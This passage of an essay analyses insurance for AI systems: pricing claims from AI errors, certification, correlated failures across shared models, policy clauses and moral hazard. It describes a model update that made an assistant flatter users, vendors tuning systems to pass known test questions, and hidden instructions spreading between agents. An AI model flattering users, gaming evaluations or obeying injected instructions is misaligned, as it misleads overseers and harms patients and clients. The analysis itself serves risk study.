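The system misses 300 tumors, and six of the patients make a claim. If the insurer wants a 10% margin and makes no other adjustments, it charges $3 million. If one scan in 100 contains a tumor, that comes to $3 a scan.

The 3% comes from a test, but the 2% is little more than a guess. It is roughly what the New York hospital records from 1984 suggest, and nobody knows whether it holds for AI errors today. Uncertainty about the 2% affects the price much more than the remaining uncertainty in the test.

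| Assumption | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 3% of tumors missed, 2% of misses lead to a claim | $2.7 million |
| Miss rate at the low end of the test's range, 2.3% | $2.1 million |
| Miss rate at the high end, 3.8% | $3.4 million |
| Only 1% of misses lead to a claim | $1.35 million |
| 10% of misses lead to a claim | $13.5 million |

A better test of the AI wouldn't help an insurer predict claims, because mistakes on test scans don't lead to lawsuits. In real use, a radiologist may catch the mistake. If not, a claim follows only if the patient gets worse, finds out that an earlier scan showed the tumor and persuades a lawyer to take the case. Researchers could measure how often radiologists catch the mistakes by watching them work with the system. To find out how often the remaining mistakes lead to claims, somebody would have to review patients' records and match them to claims, as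 researchers did in New York.

The formula doesn't show this gap, because its probability term combines the chance of an error with the chance of a claim. An insurer that entered the 3% error rate as the probability would expect 300 claims a year instead of six, and would set the premium 50 times too high.

The best argument for pooling claims data is that some of it would still be useful after the developer had replaced the model. Insurers could learn how often a missed tumor leads to a lawsuit, which depends on patients, lawyers and courts, and these change more slowly than software. A shared database of AI error rates may be out of date within months.

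Tests can help compare systems even when the insurer can't use them to set an accurate price. If one system misses 3% of tumors and another misses 1.5% on the same scans, the second should cost half as much to insure, whether 1% or 10% of misses lead to claims. A hospital choosing between the two needs only that comparison. The comparison is unreliable if the systems make different kinds of mistakes. A system that misses slow-growing tumors in old patients may lead to fewer claims than one that misses fast-growing tumors in young parents, even if it misses more tumors.

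### Underwriters Laboratories and products that keep changing

Trout and colleagues see a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which property insurers founded in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires. UL wrote safety standards, tested products against them and let manufacturers put its mark on those that passed. Insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers began to look for the mark, so manufacturers without it had trouble selling their products.

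Legal requirements came later. No statute made UL's standards themselves compulsory, but electrical codes came to require an approved laboratory, such as UL, to certify certain equipment. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurers had also set up, drafted the codes.

The arc-fault circuit interrupter, for example, cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. UL published a standard for it in 1996, and the US electrical code required it from 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failures fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The device probably helped, though many older homes don't have one, and wiring and appliances also changed over those years.

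The comparison with UL is limited because an AI system can change after testing. A toaster bought in May has the same design that UL certified in March. But an AI vendor might change its system's instructions every week and replace the underlying model twice a year, so someone who uses the system in May may be using a version that AIUC has never tested.

AIUC-1 deals with this partly through its quarterly tests. Between tests, the vendor must record who approved important changes, such as a new model or the removal of a safeguard. For other changes, the standard suggests requiring approval if test performance moves by 10%. If a vendor applied that threshold to accuracy, a change that cut accuracy from 97% to 88% would not need approval on that ground, although the system would make four times as many mistakes. Applying the 10% to the error rate would be safer.

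Even when a change needs approval, the approver works for the vendor, so a harmful update could be in use for nearly three months before an outside tester saw it. AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that banks reassess the affected parts of a system after any material change, including a new model version or data source. An insurer could write the same rule into its policies.

On the other hand, a vendor could run the same few thousand questions after every update and send the results to its insurer overnight.

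An AI scribe may perform well at one hospital and badly at another with noisier rooms or a different records system. AIUC told the board that assessing the underlying model alone can't show whether a particular installation has the right controls. A vendor's certificate is therefore no substitute for testing the system in a hospital's own setup.

### Passing the test without becoming safer

If vendors lose business when they fail a test, they will work hard to pass it, which may not make their systems safer. For example, the vendor of the legal agent that gave 12 bad answers could fix the cause by comparing every answer with the text of the case. It could instead write special instructions for those 12 questions and pass a retest on them, while its customers continued to get bad answers to other questions.

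The tester's best defense against companies preparing for a particular test is to write new questions each time and keep them secret. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, which makes such preparation harder. But an insurer also wants to compare this year's score with last year's, which is harder if the questions have changed. The tester could keep one secret set for comparisons and use new questions for the rest.

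Even an honestly obtained test score may not predict claims. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers still have to learn which tests best predict them. They expect insurers to learn this during an early, labor-intensive stage, by testing policyholders often and comparing the results with their losses.

A single insurer might need a long time to learn whether test scores predict claims. Suppose it covers 40 AI systems and divides them by test score into a better half and a worse half. After a year, the better half has had 10 claims and the worse half 20. Even if scores were unrelated to claims, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about one time in ten. Several insurers could settle the question sooner by combining their results, but they would have to agree on a test and keep at least part of it unchanged, while AIUC and others are revising their tests to keep up with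 the technology.

### Who loses money on a bad certificate

AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests and issues the certificates. It also sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser thinks this arrangement raises the most serious question about AIUC-1. He compares it to credit rating agencies, which charge the companies they rate and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor also chooses its auditor, so a strict auditor could lose business to one that promises a quick and easy audit.

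The founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if a certified agent caused a loss. This is a serious argument, since an insurer that certifies a dangerous system may have to pay for the damage, whereas a rating agency kept its fee even when the bond it rated turned out to be worthless.

But the reply depends on who pays the claim. When an insurer tests the system and carries the whole risk itself, a bad test costs it money. Munich Re comes close to this with Sustaind, because one of its own companies backs the product. Armilla, as the agent, evaluates the system, but insurers at Lloyd's pay the claims. AIUC's founders are right only to the extent that AIUC keeps part of the risk. The $15 million it raised at launch would not have covered a single $50 million claim, so it would need another company to bear most of the loss on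 large policies.

An agent usually earns a commission on each policy it sells. In a hypothetical case, an agent approves an unsafe system and sells it a policy for $200,000 a year, for a 15% commission, or $30,000 a year. After three years, a claim costs the insurer $5 million. The agent has earned $90,000 and owes nothing toward the claim. It may lose its contract with the insurer, but malpractice claims take so long to close that it could sell many more bad policies first. If the agent had agreed to pay 5% of claims, it would have owed $250,000 for this one, and would have had a much better reason to test the system properly.

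The insurer could also protect itself by holding back part of the commission until the claims are known, or by hiring someone else to repeat a sample of the agent's tests. Repeating the tests would also help with a danger that AIUC itself raised with the Financial Stability Board, that relying on a few testers could become a source of "correlated false confidence".

None of this applies to a vendor that gets a certificate but buys no insurance. If its agent then harms a client, AIUC may lose some of its reputation but has no claim to pay. A hospital or law firm that relies on a certificate should therefore ask whether anyone has insured the system based on that certificate, and how much of a loss the tester would have to pay.

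## Correlated losses when many users depend on one model

An insurer that tests a hospital's AI system can estimate from the test how often the system will fail, but not whether the systems of a thousand other policyholders will fail in the same week. Two faulty software updates show how such correlated losses can arise.

### Two bad updates

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the installed software expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21, so the software read from the wrong part of memory and the computers crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike had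 a fix in about an hour, but it took until July 29 to get about 99% of the machines back online.

Parametrix, which monitors cloud services, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. Healthcare lost the most, $1.94 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Fortune (2024) reports that Delta Air Lines put its cost at $500 million.

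Insurers paid for little of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Parametrix expected cyber policies to cover only 10–20% of the Fortune 500's losses, according to Insurance Business' *Insured losses From CrowdStrike outages could hit $1.08 Billion among Fortune 500*. *A Closer Look* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, estimates insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion for the whole cyber market, or 2–6% of a year's premiums. The outage hit fewer than 1% of insured companies. Cyber policies typically pay for lost business only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, which gave many companies time to recover. These were early estimates, but a year later people in the industry still called the financial impact negligible, while also describing the outage as a "close call", according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*.

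The second update, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, made GPT-4o in ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had probably combined to cause this. The company's tests had generally looked good, and a small group of trial users had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. The withdrawal began on April 28 and took about a day.

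ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Insurers' potential payouts depend on how many of those users relied on it for work. If one user in a million had made a professional mistake that cost $450,000, the average malpractice claim used earlier, the total would have been $225 million. That total is a guess about scale. OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the update reached systems that other businesses had built on the model.

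An overly agreeable model is harder to notice than the CrowdStrike outage, which was widely known within hours. A physician types in a wrong diagnosis, the model agrees, and the patient sues two years later. If the claim files don't mention the model, a thousand physicians could make that mistake on the same weekend without their insurers ever connecting the claims.

### Why adding customers stops helping

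Suppose an insurer sells *n* policies, each with probability *p* of a claim during the year. The correlation between claims on any two policies is *r*, which is 0 if a claim on one does not change the probability of a claim on the other, and 1 if the two policies always have claims together. The expected number of claims is *np*, whatever the correlation.

The variance measures how far the number tends to stray from that average. Each policy contributes *p*(1 − *p*). There are also *n*(*n* − 1) ways to pair one policy with another, counting both orders, and each pair contributes *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). Adding these up gives

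variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

With 10,000 policies and a 1% chance of a claim on each, the insurer expects 100 claims. If *r*, the correlation between claims on any two policies, is 0, the standard deviation is about 10, and more than 130 claims would be very unusual. If *r* is only 0.05, the standard deviation is about 223.

| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation, *r* = 0 | Standard deviation, *r* = 0.05 |
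|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 223 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 31 | 2,225 |

Insurance normally works because a large group is more predictable than a small one. In the third column, the standard deviation falls from 31% of expected claims at 1,000 policies to 3% at 100,000, but in the last column it stays above 220% however many policies the insurer sells. Dividing *n* by the term in square brackets gives the number of independent policies that would be equally predictable. For 10,000 policies with a correlation of 0.05, that number is 20, which is also the maximum (1/*r*) for any number of policies.

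### Capital, premiums and reinsurance

The standard deviation doesn't show what a bad year looks like. In the simplest case, every policyholder uses the same model, which develops a serious flaw in some years and works normally in the rest. Every row below has a 1% average chance of a claim and a correlation of 0.05.

| How often a serious flaw occurs | Claims in a normal year | Claims in a year with the flaw |
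|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | 49 | 1,070 |
| Once in 50 years | 68 | 1,657 |
| Once in 200 years | 84 | 3,239 |

In the middle row, where each claim is $450,000, claims cost an average of $45 million a year but about $746 million in the bad year. The insurer therefore needs access to roughly $700 million more than it expects to pay. If claims were independent, it would need only $13.5 million more, enough for 30 extra claims. An 8% annual return to the investors who provide the $700 million would add about $5,600 to each premium, on top of $4,500 for expected claims. With independent claims, the return would add $108.

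A competitor might not charge the extra $5,600. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without the flaw. In that case, the record will contain 68 claims a year, and even the $4,500 will look too high.

Insurers usually pass the losses from their worst years to reinsurers, which can pool the risk of hurricanes in Florida with that of earthquakes in Japan. But a hospital in Miami and one in Tokyo may use the same AI model. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the failure of a shared model therefore defeats traditional reinsurance pooling and resembles terrorism or pandemic risk. This slightly overstates the problem, since a reinsurer could still hold some AI risk alongside its other risks if it limited the amount and charged for the capital held against it.

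The table also shows that the correlation alone doesn't determine how much capital an insurer needs, since an insurer in the last row needs about three times as much as one in the first. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a similar point about AI models, that the average correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Chen gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but underestimating joint failures by half could bankrupt an insurer. Chen compares the underestimate to a known weakness in the models banks used to price bundles of loans.

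### A known flaw is not the problem

Policyholders can share a weakness without their claims being correlated. If every hospital's system misses 3% of tumors and the insurer knows this, total claims are still predictable because the hospitals have different patients. The insurer is in danger when the true rate differs from the one it used, because it has then mispriced every policy.

Suppose the insurer with 10,000 policies can't tell whether the chance of a claim is 0.5% or 1.5%, and thinks each equally likely. It still expects 100 claims, but its uncertainty has the same effect as a correlation of 0.0025 between claims, which raises the standard deviation from 10 to 51. A good test of the shared model would bring the standard deviation back down. Performance evaluations therefore reduce correlation as well as helping the insurer set a price, at least until the developer updates the model.

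### How much the models have in common

Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of AI deployments. Even if the three had equal shares, two deployments picked at random would have the same provider at least 21% of the time. Each provider sells several models, so those two deployments wouldn't necessarily use the same one.

An insurer could try to spread its policyholders across providers, as a property insurer avoids covering a whole street. This helps only if different providers' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using over 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company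 agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even across companies.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli put this into the same formula used for the 10,000 policies and got 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, so the nine models were equivalent to roughly two independent ones.

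Switching to a different family of models may not help much. For two models with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation *ρ* between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read models' judgments from their internal activity and found that errors had a correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. If two models each wrongly accept 10% of false statements, both would accept 4.2% of them at the first correlation and 3.3% at the second, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. In the study's data, pairing models from different families cut the share of false statements that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the judgments, the share rose slightly. A more accurate second model would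 usually be a better choice than one picked only because it comes from another company.

There is similar evidence from medicine. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 written radiology questions. On the 15 most dangerous questions, between 53% and 97% of the models chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient. When the researchers combined models in panels of three, all three chose the same wrong answer about 6% of the time.

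In *LiveMedBench* (2026), two models shared an average of about 39 of the 100 medical cases on which each did worst. The paper reaches a more optimistic conclusion from its overlap score of 0.24, which divides the shared cases by all the cases on either list. Chance alone would produce 39 shared cases only if the benchmark had about 260 cases. With 2,000 cases, chance would produce five.

Human errors seem to be less correlated than model errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that clinicians and language models fail for different reasons. For instance, a physician makes more mistakes when tired, while a model may change its answer when the same facts appear in a different order. That is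 a good argument for human review, but models may also have learned physicians' bad habits from medical texts. A hospital would have to test both on the same cases to measure how often they fail together.

None of these figures can be used directly as *r* in the variance formula, because they measure whether two models fail on the same question, while an insurer needs to know whether two hospitals, with different patients, will have claims in the same year. The studies do show that a second model is a weaker check than it appears and that moving customers between providers removes less risk than an insurer might hope.

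Shared mistakes may also be harder to discover. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) notes that a client who checks a firm's work with the same model can miss the same error, and then cannot prove that the firm failed. The insurer would then receive fewer claims than the firm's errors warrant.

### Flaws, outages, attacks and court rulings

Many policyholders can suffer losses together for quite different reasons, and a precaution that works against one can be useless against another.

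| Cause | Example | Does a backup from another provider help? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared flaw | An update makes a model agree with users' mistakes | Only after somebody notices, and only if the other model lacks the flaw |
| Outage | A provider's models go offline | Yes, if the backup is ready |
| Common attack | Hidden instructions spread from one AI agent to another | Not if the attack also works on the backup |
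| Court ruling | A court makes hospitals liable for errors they thought were the developer's | No |

Flaws outside the model can also cause correlated losses. Trout and colleagues describe a weakness in Salesforce's widely used AI agents that could have leaked customers' data from all of them. They say researchers have found most such weaknesses before anyone exploited them at scale, and that attacks able to disrupt AI agents everywhere have so far appeared only as demonstrations. They also worry about agents interacting in ways nobody planned, as trading programs have done in sudden market crashes.

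A court ruling can cause correlated losses even if the AI system keeps working exactly as before. If a state's highest court decided that a deployer is liable for every error its system makes, patients could sue over errors from years ago, provided the deadline for suing had not passed. Under claims-made policies, many of those claims would fall in the same policy year. Retesting the model would not reduce them. Trout and colleagues think a widely accepted standard could make rulings more predictable, because judges could compare a deployer's conduct with it.

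### What limits the damage

Most companies that build applications on these models keep a backup from another provider ready to take over, according to Trout and colleagues. This is a strong defense against an outage. But a hospital's insurer may have tested the system only with its usual model, in which case physicians would be relying on an untested combination of application and backup model during an outage.

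Developers also repair flaws quickly. The system in the earlier example, which advises on two million patient visits a year, normally leads to 20 claims a year. If an update made claims a hundred times as likely and the developer withdrew it after four days, about 22 patients would make a claim, roughly doubling the year's total. If nobody noticed for six months, about 1,000 would. The benefit of quick repair therefore depends mostly on how soon somebody notices the flaw. OpenAI noticed in days partly because flattery is easy for users to see. A slight drop in accuracy at detecting one kind of tumor would be much harder to see.

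Hospitals also use the same model in different ways. One may give it the patient's full record and have a radiologist check every answer, while another does neither. Wind and colleagues found that the setup, such as what reference material the model received, explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while the model's family explained 8%. One setup gave the model notes written by clinicians who knew the correct answer, which no hospital could do in practice, so the 45% probably overstates the effect. The finding is still a reason to expect that a shared flaw would harm patients at some hospitals far more than at others.

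### Low limits, exclusions and clauses that combine claims

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung et al., 2026) compares 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concludes that dependence on a few models is the clearest example of a new problem for insurers. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb one very large AI loss but not an upstream provider's mistake that produces "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

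For now, insurers mostly avoid the problem. The low limits on specialist AI policies protect the insurer from one enormous lawsuit, but a shared failure can lead to claims on every policy. A thousand hospitals with $25 million limits could together claim $25 billion. The insurer also has to limit how many of its customers depend on the same model, and Trout and colleagues say nobody is systematically tracking this.

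Some policies exclude losses from large outages at the companies that provide the models. Trout and colleagues go further and advise insurers to exclude losses from upstream failures in general until they can measure the risk. But an upstream failure is harder to define than an outage. When a legal AI tool invents a court case, the error usually comes from the upstream model, so an insurer could use a broad exclusion to deny claims for almost every mistake the customer bought the policy to cover.

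An aggregation clause treats related claims as one. Suppose a hospital's policy pays up to $5 million per claim and $20 million a year, after the hospital pays the first $100,000 of each claim. Suppose also that one flaw in an AI model injures 40 patients, and each injury costs $400,000. If the claims count separately, the insurer pays $12 million and the hospital $4 million. If they count as one, the insurer pays $5 million and the hospital $11 million.

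The clause can also favor the hospital. If each injury cost $90,000, separate claims would all fall below the deductible and the insurer would pay nothing. As a single claim, they would cost the insurer $3.5 million.

Whether claims are combined depends on what the policy requires them to have in common, which lawyers call the unifying factor. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify it. The wording "the same defect in the same model version" would combine the 40 injuries, whereas "the same model provider" could also combine them with an unrelated billing error. Neither wording would cap the insurer's total payout across different hospitals, because the clause in each policy applies only to that policyholder's claims.

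Competition could weaken these protections. S&P Global (2025) reports that in the softening cyber market, insurers may start covering risks they once excluded, including disruption at suppliers outside the technology industry. AI insurers might drop their upstream exclusions for the same reason, without knowing any more about the risk.

### Scenarios for a bad year

Because nobody has decades of data on shared AI failures, insurers would have to estimate their cost from scenarios, as they do for cyberattacks. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, put the insured cost of the CrowdStrike outage at $400 million to $1.5 billion and estimated that a loss that large would occur every two to six years. Insurers hold capital against far worse events, of a size expected once in 200 years. CyberCube thinks a ransomware attack that disabled the same computers would have cost much more than the outage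 did.

Cyber risk models have gaps that would matter even more for AI. Guy Carpenter says that some included only malicious events, so they had no equivalent of the CrowdStrike accident. It also warns that insurers may be preparing for one huge catastrophe when they should worry more about several medium-sized ones, which it calls "Kitty Cats". Five such events happened between May 2023 and July 2024. If they all fell in the same reinsurance period, they could add more than ten points to the industry's loss ratio. Intelligent Insurer's *Beazley rides CrowdStrike easy street on below-par notifications* (2024) reports that the head of the insurer Beazley said the CrowdStrike outage had led to only a small fraction of the notifications it received after some less famous failures.

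Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have published detailed cyber scenarios. In July, Trout and colleagues called on modeling firms, academics and regulators to do the same for AI and to estimate the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. A useful scenario for malpractice insurers might be an update to a shared model that makes radiology systems miss one kind of tumor for three months. The modelers would have to estimate how many hospitals use the model, how many of the missed tumors a radiologist would catch, how many patients would sue and which year's policies would pay. Their estimates would be rough, but an insurer could see whether the loss was closer to $50 million or $5 billion.

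### Certified hospitals and an uncertified model

An insurer can examine a hospital's AI system, approve the hospital's procedures and issue a policy that excludes failures of the underlying model. The insurer may correctly assess the risks it covers at each of 500 hospitals, but it owes nothing if a faulty update to that model injures patients at all of them.

The exclusion also makes the policy weaker evidence that the AI is reliable. Because an insurer loses nothing on a risk it has excluded, it has little financial reason to test the shared model for flaws, even though this is where one mistake could harm the most people. A patient who hears that a hospital's AI is insured is unlikely to know about the exclusion. Hospitals and law firms should ask whether their policy covers errors that originate in the model and whether that cover continues after a model update.

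An insurer that covered failures shared by many policyholders would have a much stronger motive to look for them, and could afford to. Concentration makes losses worse, but it also means that one good test protects many people. A $5 million test of a model used by 10,000 policyholders would cost $500 per policy.

The insurer could also require customers to adopt updates at different times, if the provider lets them stay on an older version. CrowdStrike now releases updates in stages. If 5% of hospitals tried a new version first and found a serious flaw within a month, the other 95% would avoid it. Guy Carpenter points out that delaying security updates leaves computers open to new attacks, so the rule would be better suited to a model that reads scans than to the software that protects it from hackers.

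## Moral hazard and the proposals to require insurance

An insurer can test a model and stagger its updates, but much of the risk depends on whether people at the hospital or law firm using it check its answers. Checking costs money, and the hospital or firm may check less once an insurer pays for the mistakes. Some scholars nevertheless want governments to make AI companies buy insurance, because they expect insurers to demand more care than the companies would take on their own.

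### What a year of human review is worth

Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI system to answer clients' tax questions. Its errors cost an average of $100,000 a year in damages. Paying an accountant to review the answers would cost $40,000 a year and cut the damages to $30,000. Without insurance, the firm would pay for the review because it would avoid $70,000 in damages.

If the insurer covers all damages and charges the same premium whether or not anyone reviews the answers, the firm saves $40,000 a year by doing without the accountant. The insurer can change this incentive by making the firm pay part of each loss or by discounting the premium if the answers are reviewed.

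| Arrangement | Firm's yearly cost without review | Firm's yearly cost with review | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 | $70,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | Premium | Premium + $40,000 | No |
| Firm bears 50% of losses | Premium + $50,000 | Premium + $55,000 | No |
| Firm bears 60% of losses | Premium + $60,000 | Premium + $58,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, $50,000 discount for review | Premium | Premium − $10,000 | Yes |

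Review saves the firm money only if the firm bears more than four-sevenths of its losses, about 57%. That is a lot to ask of a customer who bought insurance to get rid of the risk. In theory, a discount for review works better. Review cuts the insurer's expected claims by $70,000, so any discount between $40,000 and $70,000 leaves both sides better off. The insurer could also combine the two, for instance by leaving the firm with 20% of its losses and giving it a $30,000 discount.

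But a discount works only if the insurer can tell whether the review happens. If it can't, it has to assume there is no review and charge at least $100,000. A firm that could prove it reviewed its answers would pay about $30,000 for insurance and $40,000 for the accountant. Moral hazard therefore costs the firm $30,000 a year too, and the firm should be willing to pay up to that much for a way to prove it does the review.

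### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

An uninsured company may also be careless if it could never pay for the damage. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

Say a startup with $1 million in assets runs an AI system that recommends drug doses. Each year there is a 1% chance that a fault will cause $20 million of harm to many patients. A $50,000 safeguard would halve that chance, preventing $100,000 of expected harm a year. But the startup can't lose more than the $1 million it has, so the safeguard reduces its own expected losses by only $5,000 a year. It would need more than $10 million in assets before the safeguard paid for itself.

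Trout mentions an effect in the other direction. Safety is slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt, because victims would take the money in a bankruptcy if the company hadn't spent it. The effect is tiny for rare disasters, and in this example it reduces the safeguard's cost to the company by $250.

If the law required the startup to buy $20 million of cover and the insurer charged according to the risk, the safeguard would cut the premium from $200,000 to $100,000 before expenses, so the startup would buy the safeguard. With a flat premium it would not, although it might use the system less or not at all because of the $200,000 bill. Even with risk-based pricing, the required limit would have to exceed $9 million for the startup to buy the safeguard. With $5 million of cover, the safeguard would save it only $30,000, including the lower expected loss of its own assets.

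The best evidence comes from research on pollution. Trout cites studies, including one of drilling companies, that found strong signs of carelessness among firms that could not pay for environmental damage. Outcomes improved when firms had to carry insurance.

### Insurers as private regulators

The best-known case for letting insurers regulate safety is Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), which they condensed into an article for the Cato Institute. They argue that government agencies inspect only a small sample of what companies do and gain little from being right, while an insurer profits from every loss it prevents after selling a policy.

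Insurers can also offer a discount for a precaution and let each customer decide whether to take it. Suppose review by an accountant would cut damages by $70,000 at each of two accounting firms, but would cost $40,000 at one and $90,000 at the other, which serves clients in six languages. A rule requiring review would make the multilingual firm spend $90,000 to cut damages by $70,000. If its insurer instead offered a $60,000 discount for review, that firm would skip the review and pay the full premium, while the other firm, offered the same discount, would hire the accountant.

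Ben-Shahar and Logue add that customers know what precautions they have taken but often not how much each one helps. An insurer with hundreds of customers can learn which precautions help most and tell them. It can also reward precautions that benefit other people. Car thieves can't tell which cars contain a Lojack, a hidden tracking device, so each one protects other people's cars too. Owners have too little reason to buy one for themselves, and insurers often give a 20% discount to those who do.

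Schwarcz, the critic of cyber insurance, and Kenneth Abraham, another scholar of insurance law, think this claims too much. An insurer that gives the accounting firm a discount gets it to hire the accountant, but the firm would have done that without insurance, so the insurer has only undone the harm that insurance caused. According to Trout, they make much the same argument about deductibles, which they see as a reduction in insurance rather than a way for insurers to make people careful. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behavior more than its size would suggest.

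Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that insurers may not profit from the safety they pay for. An insurer might spend $500,000 working out which kinds of tax answers most need review, and train its customers to catch the errors. A competitor that spent nothing could then offer those safer customers a lower price. Courts can hold insurers liable for the safety services they provide, which gives insurers another reason to provide few of them.

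### When insurers do more good than harm

Trout argues that whether insurers make people more careful depends on how careful those people would be without insurance. If they would already take the right amount of care, insurers can at best restore the care that moral hazard removes. Insurers can raise care above its uninsured level only when something else makes people careless, such as too few assets, overconfidence or a race against competitors. Even then, insurers' efforts must outweigh the moral hazard they create.

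Trout expects insurers to do the most good with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and much less with small, frequent harms to a company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. His examples of these smaller harms include a person following bad advice from an AI model. Most errors in medicine and law would fall into this group.

However, customers can only punish carelessness they can see. A patient doesn't know whether the radiologist checked the AI system's reading, and Trout accepts that care falls further short when customers can't judge safety. Insurers can probably do more in medicine than his general rule implies.

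Insurers also put more effort into large commercial clients, because one inspection of a hospital chain protects a lot of money. They will probably just send a solo lawyer a questionnaire.

Trout also finds that nearly all the prominent successes involve mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders, and he includes examples from the legal profession. Members of a mutual share the savings when claims fall, and they may know enough about each other's work to notice carelessness. Even skeptics accept that specialized insurers can be effective. This favors the professions, which already have specialized and member-owned insurers. The Harvard insurer that pushed for better anesthesia belonged to the medical community it covered.

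One danger is specific to negligence law, which compares a professional with her competent colleagues. Trout argues that insurers would help bring weaker professionals up to the usual standard but wouldn't necessarily help raise it. An insurer that covered nearly all radiologists, for example, might not want to pay for research that raised the standard, because every customer who hadn't caught up would become easier to sue.

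### Do lawsuits make physicians more careful?

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no link between the risk of liability and the quality or results of care. This weakens the claim, made in a 1991 article published by the Cato Institute, that the prospect of a lawsuit is a powerful way to keep up the quality of medical care.

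*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used the fact that active-duty members of the US military cannot sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, although their families can. Where patients couldn't sue, spending on hospital care was about 5% lower, and the researchers found no evidence of harm to patients. This suggests that physicians respond to the threat of a lawsuit even when the government would pay the damages, but partly by providing care that doesn't help patients.

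Other evidence, however, suggests that weaker liability makes care worse. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zabinski and Black studied five states that capped damages in malpractice cases and found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common afterwards.

None of these studies isolates the effect of insurance, since almost every physician has it. Physicians may respond weakly to liability because insurers pay the damages, which would be moral hazard. The reason could equally be that so few negligent injuries lead to claims that even an uninsured physician would have little to fear.

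Other kinds of insurance offer cleaner comparisons. Trout cites one study that found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers bought car insurance. In another, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount were already safer than other drivers, and became 30% safer when monitored. Insurance sometimes seems to increase frequent, minor pollution, but seems to reduce disasters such as leaking storage tanks. Ben-Shahar and Logue report some direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers based premiums on each employer's injury record, especially at larger firms.

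The monitored drivers are the most useful precedent for AI, because software can record whether a radiologist opened a scan before approving the system's reading, and how long it was open.

### The physician who stops reading the notes

A physician uses an AI scribe for 30 patients a day. Reading each note properly takes two minutes, so she can save an hour a day by signing them unread. Her insurer would pay for nearly all the damage from a missed error. She would still have to go through any lawsuit, but the notes are usually right, and after a few months without trouble she might stop reading them even if she had no insurance.

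A deductible on the hospital's policy wouldn't necessarily help. It would give the hospital a reason to tell physicians to read the notes, but a physician with 30 patients would still have no extra hour to read them. Making reading the notes a condition of cover wouldn't help much either, since the usual proof is that the physician clicked a button saying she had read them.

The hospital could measure a physician's attention directly by planting errors in some notes and removing any that she missed before the notes entered the medical record. If its physicians caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the insurer would know that they catch about 60%, and could offer a discount for reaching 80%. This would be more intrusive than anything malpractice insurers seem to ask for now. Physicians would hate it at first, and a patient's lawyer would want the results.

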